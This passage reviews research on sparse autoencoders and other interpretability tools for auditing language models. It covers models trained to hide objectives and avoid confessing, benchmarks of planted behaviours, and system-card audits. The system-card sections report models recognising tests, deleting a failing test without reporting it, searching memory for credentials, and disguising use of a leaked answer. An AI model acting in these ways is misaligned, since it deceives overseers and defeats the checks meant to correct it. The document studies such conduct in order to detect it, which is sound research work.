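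*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this training worked. The model first learned from text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper from the University of Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

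Researchers can use the other five preferences to check whether such a model has learned an objective or just a list of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B and also left five preferences out of the later training. That training made the model act more often on those five too, although it had only read about them. Concealment also fits the objective, because the documents claim that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

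Four human teams investigated Anthropic's model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, since differences in skill could explain the result. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in this early work depended crucially on access to the training data, which affects how much credit SAEs deserve.

### Latents as a way to search the training data

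An auditor can use an SAE in this game by finding which latents are active on the token that marks the start of the model's reply, then reading the training passages that activate those latents most strongly. Anthropic had trained its SAE on text that included the synthetic documents, so these passages could lead the auditor to the Oxford paper. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the interpretability tools that had helped auditors win did so by helping them trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data.

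In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replayed the game with an AI agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers concluded that interpretability and semantic search, which finds training text by its meaning, were both key to winning. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

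In the same project, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training text lacked the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE was essentially a complicated way to search for incriminating text. If so, the natural baseline is an ordinary search of the same text.

They tested this in 2026 with a newer agent. Search alone worked well when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents. It often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and spent most of their time searching that data.

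This suggests that SAEs added little for auditors who could search the data. A text search doesn't use the model's activations, so by Marks's reasoning about baselines, the result counts against interpretability in general on this task. However, this was an easy case for search, because many documents discussed the objective openly and used a phrase that an auditor might guess. An SAE could be more useful if the auditor had no idea what to search for, because it can point to relevant passages without a query.

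Auditors could also get some information by having the model write something other than an assistant's reply. For example, they could give it the beginning of a text about an assistant that behaves strangely and let it continue with an explanation. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that 11.4% of such samples from Anthropic's model revealed information about reward-model biases. If the samples were independent, 20 attempts would have a 91% chance of producing at least one that did (1 − 0.886²⁰), but an auditor would still have to tell it apart from the wrong explanations. The method almost never worked on the public version after that version was trained not to confess.

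The researchers then examined the public version with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on ordinary conversations. One latent was active when the model acted on several biases, such as writing needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, which suggests that the model had linked its habits to the content of those documents. But in the original Llama model, the latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor would probably have learned little from its usual label. The researchers had also searched for the latent using prompts from the data used to train the biases, which a real auditor might not have. They were unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

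### AuditBench

A tool can do well in one game because it happens to suit that game's secret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They used 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tasks by writing code that only passes the tests. They trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two ways to plant it and two ways to discourage confessions. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.

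The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the test model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 896 times with each tool, 16 times on each test model.

The best tools got unusual output from a model in three ways: making it continue plain text, making it write the user's next message, and forcing its reply to begin with chosen words. In the most successful versions, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs for one of these methods and collected the results.

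| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without generated inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

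Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit on any type of test model. The logit lens, an older method that shows which next tokens a model's intermediate activations make most likely, also provided little benefit. Two other interpretability tools did better, each beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours: the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and steering the test model in a direction associated with confessing.

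Interpretability tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 46.9% across the five interpretability tools, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone, but it reached 86.6% when the model continued plain text with generated inputs. On models with the stronger training against confession, the interpretability tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. An unhelpful tool can lower the success rate because the agent spends its limited effort on false leads.

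SAEs clearly helped in one case, with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. Conversation alone revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAEs raised this to 8. Latents about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the methods with generated inputs succeeded in 15. An auditor with any of those tools would have had much less to gain from an SAE.

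In another case, the SAE found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. A model that cheated on programming tests had active latents with labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check for cheating. A better auditor might have done so, so the agent may be responsible for some of the SAE's poor performance. The same problem affected other tools, though. Summaries of test conversations directly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

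The SAE tool was also rather limited. It gave the agent the labels of latents that were active on 50 fixed prompts, excluding any that seemed incoherent. The agent could not run the SAE on its own prompts, although it could give hints to the tools that generated inputs. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on activations from the original Llama model, before the behaviours were planted. A more flexible tool might have done better, so AuditBench gives a fair estimate of what this kind of SAE tool adds for this agent, but not of the most that SAEs could add. The agent had only one extra tool at a time, so the results also don't show whether adding the SAE tool to the best other tool would help.

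### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that describes activations in sentences. Like an SAE, an NLA learns to rebuild activation vectors, but it does so from a short text instead of a list of active latents.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a new vector ĥ. Training tries to reduce the squared error

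‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ depends on h only through the words in z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models as follows:

1. Another language model summarises many pieces of text. The verbalizer practises writing each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor practises recovering the activation from the summary.
2. The researchers take new activations, and the verbalizer writes descriptions of them.
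3. The reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description, and training adjusts it to reduce the error.
4. The verbalizer receives a higher reward when the error is smaller, so reinforcement learning makes descriptions that allow a good reconstruction more likely.
5. The last three steps repeat.

After the practice in the first step, the NLA accounts for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and the full training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The squared error does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the practice step, some NLAs began to produce garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions were probably not a hidden code between the two models.

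The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Anthropic's 2025 test model, this time based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the auditor, they chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original paper about the game. To win, the auditor had to find that the model was knowingly exploiting biases of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Without NLAs, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, including SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAEs did not reliably improve the success rate in any condition, including when the agent could search the training data. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected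 them. In a typical win, an agent with an NLA got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

The NLA clearly beat the SAE on this task, but the SAE hadn't been trained on the synthetic documents, as the one that proved useful in 2025 had. The researchers trained both tools on generic text because an auditor may not have the harmful data, or there may be no particular data to find. The NLA could still draw on the documents indirectly, since it started as a copy of a model that had learned from them. An auditor with access to a model's weights could also start from a copy, so the comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that NLAs would beat an SAE trained on the right data.

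Some choices may also have made the result look better than an auditor could expect on an unfamiliar model. The researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. At a later layer, NLA outputs covered specific habits but not the concept behind them, and a real auditor would not know in advance which layer to use. The researchers had also changed the grading rules, which had given too little credit for evidence from inside the model. This change is sensible, but it helps tools that produce such evidence.

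NLAs raised the agent's success rate when it could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, where search alone already worked well. They also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Using the NLA then means generating about 500 tokens for each activation, whereas an SAE needs only a few simple calculations.

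The most serious weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain false claims. For example, a description of a model's activations while it was writing a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but cannot check a claim about what the model is thinking this way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. SAEs are less prone to this because each latent's strength comes from a simple calculation.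 The researchers compared NLA descriptions with active latents and generally found strong agreement, so SAEs may be useful for checking NLAs even where SAEs are worse at finding the answer.

### Planted and natural objectives

All these results come from models whose makers planted the problem. Some features of the planted objectives are realistic, since language models do learn to exploit flaws in reward models, and sycophancy is partly a result of this. Training test models not to confess is also a reasonable way to imitate a model that hides its aims. Without this training, many test models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would make almost any tool look good.

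The way researchers plant objectives is less realistic. In the 2025 game, documents explained the secret in detail, which helped any method that could retrieve them. A natural objective might come from thousands of small rewards, with no document naming it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, according to which this kind of narrow training changes a small part of a model's activations in ways that are easy to interpret. Interpretability tools may therefore do worse on a natural objective that is spread more widely through the model.

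The bias could also go the other way for SAEs. An invented theory about reward models is rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text is unlikely to have a latent for it. Flattery and the wish to please are common, so an SAE may well have latents for them, but they are also easy to notice in conversation. In AuditBench, the agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond just by talking to the model. SAEs would help most with objectives that are familiar enough to have a latent but hard to see in the model's behaviour, and it isn't clear how common such objectives are.

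Auditors' success also depends on the type of deception. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Auditors did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where some models deliberately underperformed on tests. A quick look with SAEs afterwards was inconclusive.

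Researchers can get closer to natural cases by letting misbehaviour develop during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces experiments in which models learn to cheat on coding tasks and then behave badly on unrelated tests. Nobody has to specify the wider misbehaviour in advance, though prompts or synthetic documents still help start the process. Such models would be a good next test for auditing tools, but auditors would be harder to score because nobody would know the full answer.

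Researchers can also study odd behaviour that models already show. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. They then asked agents to predict how each edit would change the behaviour. Agents with tools that read activations predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. The task differs from uncovering a secret, since the behaviour is already visible and only its cause is unknown. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that an advantage on planted objectives will carry over to ordinary failures.

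## Use in safety work on frontier models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used SAEs in work on their own models since 2025. When a developer examines its leading model before release, nobody has planted a secret for the auditors to find, and there may be nothing wrong with the model. The findings can also have practical consequences, such as a change to the next round of training. Both companies usually combine SAEs with other tools, so the SAE may have contributed little to a success for interpretability.

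### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which a model working on its own can misbehave, apparently without being caught. In one, company emails reveal that the model has been sharing trade secrets with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's answers mentioned that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

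Sonnet 4.5's outputs stated that it might be in a test, so researchers could notice this without an SAE. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned testing unprompted in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When asked directly to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models, so it had apparently become more likely to mention testing without getting better at recognizing it.

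Researchers could not tell from transcripts whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recognised tests without mentioning it, or how it would behave if it did not recognise them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how they looked for answers in the model's activations.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had grown. On the misalignment tests, several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. The researchers singled out four latents, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots they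 measured only the prompts, before the model answered, so the growth did not just reflect the model's own remarks about testing. The top-ten lists also contained latents for word fragments and for colons in data files, so picking out the meaningful ones took some judgement.

A method without an SAE pointed the same way. It exaggerates whatever training has changed by adjusting the score of each possible next token:

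amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

With α = 1, a token whose score rose from 2 to 3 gets a score of 4. The exaggerated model flagged tests more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did, and it expressed suspicion about one scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had treated as real.

The researchers wanted to know how the model would behave if it did not recognise that it was being tested. They took 14 directions linked to this recognition and, one direction at a time, subtracted them from the model's activations at every token.

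| Source of the direction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents that grew during post-training | 4 | "Fake or suspicious content" |
| Other SAE latents, found by less systematic methods | 6 | "Living in a simulation or dream" |
| Contrasting prompts, with no SAE | 4 | Activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those on "The following is a real scenario" |

All 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in the honeypots. Most of the misbehaviour rates were between 0% and 5%, and the highest was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that the meaning of the chosen latents mattered. The control is weaker evidence for the directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers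 did not set those to the same length.

The card's text does not specify whether a latent or a pair of prompts produced the 8–9%. In a second experiment, an AI agent ran longer audits based on 50 instructions, and at least two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the "fictional" and "real" prompts. Without an SAE, Anthropic would still have had the second direction, which exposed the problem and required only two short sentences to make. The SAE contributed more to the diagnosis, because it showed without any labelled examples that something related to fakery had grown during training, although the model's own remarks had already suggested where to look.

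The 8% figure is an unreliable estimate of the model's true rate of misalignment. It is the highest of 14 results, and with only 100 prompts the statistical uncertainty runs from about 4% to 15%. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, which Anthropic says is unusual when models misbehave without steering. Steering produced misbehaviour in at most a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and in none on a test about financial crimes. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain part of the model's improvement, but probably not all of it.

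Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and concluded that it urgently needed more realistic tests. DeepMind's interpretability team later cited the audit as an example of the practical work it wanted to do more of. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic changed its training for the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic left out the honeypot-like prompts used to train Sonnet 4.5 and removed some parts of training that had accidentally encouraged remarks about testing. Opus 4.5 still made such remarks about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but when Anthropic steered it with both SAE latents and contrasting prompts, its rate of misalignment hardly changed. Hua guessed that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. The audit may have prompted the training changes, but the transcripts alone were a good reason to make them.

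### OpenAI and the "toxic persona"

A model trained to do one narrow thing badly can become harmful in general. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that it also happens with other kinds of bad training data, during reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and in models without safety training. A developer could cause it by accident, so it would help to know what changes inside the model.

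The researchers used an SAE with about 2 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o before its assistant training. They looked for the cause in two steps:

1. Compare the model's activations before and after the bad training, and keep the latents that changed most.
2. Steer with each of these latents, and measure how often the model's answers become misaligned.

The second step matters because many latents could change without affecting whether answers are harmful. Latent number 10 was the best at making the original model misaligned. In the training data, it was activated most strongly by quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, it responded most to those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they turned the latent up, and named it the "toxic persona" latent. This label is better supported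 than most because it is based on the latent's effects as well as the text that activates it.

Steering towards the latent made a normal model misaligned, and steering away from it made misaligned models behave better. The latent was also active in every emergently misaligned model the researchers examined, so a developer might check for it after each round of training. However, the researchers had found the latent by studying such models. A harder test would use models that the tester does not already know to be misaligned or harmless, including harmless ones that have learned to write fictional villains.

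*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) has since found a similar result in four open-weight models, comparing SAE latents before and after training that made the models misaligned. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also return misaligned models almost to normal. In a million web documents, the text most closely linked to the harmful latents included stories about villains and domination. These findings make it unlikely that the earlier result was specific to GPT-4o or OpenAI's SAE.

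OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examines the latents that became weaker. Several represent helpful assistant personas, and steering experiments link them to good behaviour. Bad training seems to weaken the assistant's usual character as well as strengthen a harmful one.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) used attribution to estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer, much as SHIFT did for a classifier's score. Attribution can give a different result from comparing activations.

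| | Strength before training | Strength after | Effect on the answer per unit | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 1 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Latent B | 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Latent A changed most, so it would rank first in the comparison, but latent B contributed far more to the answer. Attribution also requires only one model, so a developer could use it on a bad answer without an unaffected copy of the model for comparison. Attribution is only an estimate, so steering remains a useful check.

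A simpler method might also have found the toxic persona. The natural baseline is the difference in means between the model's activations before and after the bad training. A researcher could label that direction as they would a latent, from the documents whose activations extend furthest along it. The SAE's main advantage is that it splits the overall change into parts. The difference in means might mix a harmful persona with a change in writing style, and a researcher would have trouble telling which part mattered.

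A researcher who already suspected a persona would not need to compare models. They could use Anthropic's method for building "persona vectors", which is to prompt a model to act with different personalities and subtract the activations. OpenAI also had a clue that didn't come from the SAE, because the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of its misaligned reasoning models. OpenAI says that reading this reasoning is useful but may not stay so, and models such as GPT-4o don't write any. The SAE therefore contributed most on GPT-4o, where it suggested a hypothesis that researchers could not have found in written reasoning.

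In May 2025, another group was already using SAEs to find similar latents in Llama and Qwen models, and it stopped when it learned of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's team was therefore probably replaceable. But because both groups used SAEs, this doesn't show whether another method could have replaced SAEs.

OpenAI had made the models misaligned on purpose to study them, so the result could not affect a release decision. Its practical value depends on whether developers use these latents to catch accidental misalignment, and whether they catch it sooner than ordinary tests would.

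### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, Anthropic had more tools. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE latents alongside activation oracles and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the parts of a model influence one another on a given input. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, has a long chapter on the model's activations. Most of that work used early versions, and Anthropic says some of the worst behaviour was rarer or absent in the final one.

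The most practical use of SAEs in the Mythos Preview card is for monitoring reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes a process with four steps:

1. For each concept on a list, such as deception, cheating or distress, use contrasting examples to find latents that respond to it.
2. Regularly sample transcripts from training, and flag those in which a latent's highest strength is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
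3. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. Have people review the most worrying groups.

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A latent for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying them. The solution worked, so the score would not have revealed a problem, but rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Other latents flagged a model searching for the files containing its grading criteria.

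Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered. This is the clearest case in the system cards of SAEs changing how a developer trained a model. But the process starts with a list of known concepts and contrasting examples of each, which is enough to train linear probes. Anthropic could also have had a language model read the transcripts and look for problems, as it did for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic does not report in the card how many of the problems these alternatives would have missed. One clear advantage of SAEs here is that the researchers could also add latents for concepts they came across only while studying individual transcripts.

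The chapter's other findings came from a mixture of tools. The activation verbalizer is the half of an NLA that describes activations in words.

| Question | SAE latents | Probes and vectors from contrasting examples | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training episodes deserve a closer look? | Main tool | Not used to flag episodes | Not used to flag episodes |
| Does the model register that an action breaks rules? | Yes, in several episodes | Not the main evidence | Broadly agreed with the latents |
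| What makes destructive actions more likely? | Tested, but not among the groups with reliable effects | Emotion and persona vectors | Not used for steering |
| Does the model recognise tests without saying so? | Not used | A probe, which was noisy | Main tool |
| What happens when researchers suppress that recognition? | Not used | Three vectors | Not used |
| Does the model secretly consider how it will be graded? | Found only related concepts | Not used | Yes, in rare cases |

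Ten of the 14 directions used to suppress test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 were SAE latents, but all three used for Mythos Preview came from contrasting prompts. The results were similar to those for Sonnet 4.5. Steering moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help users do harm, and the rate stayed below those of unsteered earlier models. Anthropic does not explain why it left out SAE latents, but their absence at least suggests that it could do this experiment without them.

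Researchers switched to the verbalizer to detect unspoken recognition. Its output, combined with the model's own remarks, indicated that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns in automated audits, usually without saying so. In about 2,700 turns from real use within Anthropic, the figure was roughly 0.3%. The verbalizer's results matched the probe's only weakly overall, but the researchers put more trust in cases that both flagged.

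In another episode, the verbalizer apparently picked up thoughts about grading that the SAE missed. The model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test and did not mention this in its report. A latent for knowingly breaking rules was active, but none for thinking about a grader was. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". Anthropic was inclined to believe the descriptions and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the concept. But verbalizer descriptions can contain made-up details, and nobody tested whether these thoughts affected what the model did.

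Some SAE findings would have been hard to guess. In one episode, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it did not have, while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When the researchers turned this latent down, the model searched less and did the task by ordinary means. When they turned it up, the model also searched less, but because it stopped and refused. The researchers think the latent represents both the risky act and the idea that it is bad. This is useful because a developer who saw the latent only as a sign of danger might suppress it everywhere and remove one of the things that make the model refuse.

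In the worst episodes, the model hid what it had done. In one, it accidentally found the answer to its task in a search, used it without saying so, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion were active, which supported the suspicion that this was deliberate. But the model had also written in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone who read the transcript could have caught it without the latents.

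Anthropic also tried to identify which changes during training had made the model overeager, but had trouble tracing them to particular latents. The same latent could have different effects at different stages of training. In some cases the researchers made more progress by searching the training data for phrases or commands that matched the behaviour, which requires no interpretability.

Later in 2026, Anthropic described NLAs as a tool for testing models before release. Anthropic's (2026) short summaries for its newest medium and small models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, cover only tests of behaviour. The Sonnet 5.5 tests included about 4,100 simulated sessions, which another AI model checked for misleading behaviour. The summaries leave out much of what the full system cards contain, so they are not evidence that Anthropic has stopped using SAEs.

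### What continued use is worth as evidence

Anthropic's researchers kept using SAEs after the disappointing results of early 2025. They have full access to their models, work to deadlines, and have other tools, so they would probably have noticed if SAEs were useless. They also trained new SAEs for both Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so past investment can't fully explain why they kept using them. This suggests that SAEs are worth at least the additional resources needed to use them at Anthropic.

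That is a much lower standard than the one in dispute. Anthropic has already paid for the software, the labelling methods and the training of its staff. A company starting from nothing would have to spend far more, and might do better to spend the money on probes or on a model that reads transcripts. Researchers also tend to use tools that they or their colleagues built. System card investigations are not controlled comparisons, because the investigators want to understand the model before release and have little reason to repeat the work without SAEs to see what they would have missed.

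A company's continued use of SAEs it has already built is only weak evidence that they add a lot to its other tools. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the company would keep using them with probability 0.9 if they add a lot and 0.6 if they add little. Someone who starts at 50% confidence that they add a lot should then move only to 60% if the company keeps using them. If it stops, they should drop to 20%, because abandoning a tool that is already built is stronger evidence than keeping it.

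Which tool a developer uses for each task is more informative than whether its system card mentions SAEs. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic still used SAEs as the main tool for monitoring training, but switched to contrasting prompts and verbalizers to study test recognition. A developer could learn more at little cost by logging every problem found during an audit, which tool found it first, and whether a second team with the same time but no SAE also found it.

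## Finding unexpected patterns in text data

SAEs have a better record when researchers search thousands of texts for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering concepts that people don't know to look for.

### The argument, step by step

Peng and colleagues first made this argument in 2025, after the negative results on probing and steering. It has five steps:

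1. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, the researcher names the concept at the start. Examples are detecting basketball players, steering a model towards flattery and removing knowledge of bioweapons.
2. Good alternatives exist for such tasks. A probe on raw activations has at least as much information as a probe on latents, and developers train language models to follow instructions, so a prompt is usually enough to steer them.
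3. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept is the answer. Examples are finding out what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it writes a rhyme.
4. The alternatives are much worse at listing candidate concepts. An SAE does this without labels, and its list is long enough to contain surprises but short enough to search.
5. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, a researcher can check it by other means. An unreliable latent ruins a detector, but in discovery it only costs the time needed to reject a bad suggestion.

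Here, "unknown" means only that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. For example, everyone is familiar with surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

The second step is convincing and consistent with DeepMind's finding that SAE reconstructions lose information a detector needs. The same loss also affects discovery. Users can catch badly labeled latents by checking suggestions, but checking cannot reveal a concept missing from the dictionary, and a user who doesn't know what to look for won't notice that it is missing.

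The third step relies mainly on two pieces of work. In the first, a set of case studies, Lindsey and colleagues used close relatives of SAEs to study a language model. They found that after the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", it already represented "rabbit", the word that would end its next line. They confirmed this by intervening on the model, but Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with another method of finding it. The second is HypotheSAEs, a method that was compared with others. It has the same five authors as the position paper.

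### How HypotheSAEs works

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start from a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as restaurant reviews and their star ratings. They want short descriptions of what predicts the outcome. The procedure is as follows:

1. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into one vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its content.
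2. The researchers train a TopK SAE on these vectors. It needs only about a thousand latents, because it has to cover one collection and not all of language.
3. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. They adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain.
4. For each of these latents, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, tests each name on 200 more texts, and the researchers keep the most accurate one.
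5. GPT-4o-mini reads texts that played no part in the earlier steps and marks which of them contain each concept. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome.

The last step does not use the SAE. Someone who distrusts latents can still accept the result, because it depends only on a plain-language description and texts the SAE never processed.

Movva and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a description can lose compared with its latent. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text contains the named concept. The separation score S is the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the latent or concept, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

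S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision and recall measure how well the concept and the latent agree. Suppose texts that activate a latent have an average outcome 0.30 higher than the rest, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.85, and both the latent and the concept are absent from 90% of texts. Then δ is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, so texts with the concept must have an average outcome at least 0.13 higher than texts without it. If recall falls to 0.60, δ rises to 0.44 and the bound no longer guarantees that texts with the concept have a higher average outcome. A latent that predicts well is therefore useful only if someone can describe it accurately.

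### Forty-five of sixty

The researchers tested the method on three real collections. The first contained pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of two headlines for the same article. The others were 220,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp and about 142,000 speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07, labelled by party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per collection. A hypothesis counted as confirmed if it predicted the outcome on new texts in a regression that included the other 19, with a p-value below 0.0025 (the usual 0.05 divided by 20).

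| Method | Source of its hypotheses | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total | Cost and time on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents that predict the outcome | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | Neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
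| HypoGeniC | A language model that reads labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

Chance cannot explain 45 successes out of 60 at a threshold this strict. The hypotheses were also fairly specific. Headlines did better if they mentioned being surprised or shocked, and worse if they asked the reader a question or described something that helped a community. Two headlines for the same article usually differ in several ways, so these results don't prove that adding shock to a headline causes more clicks.

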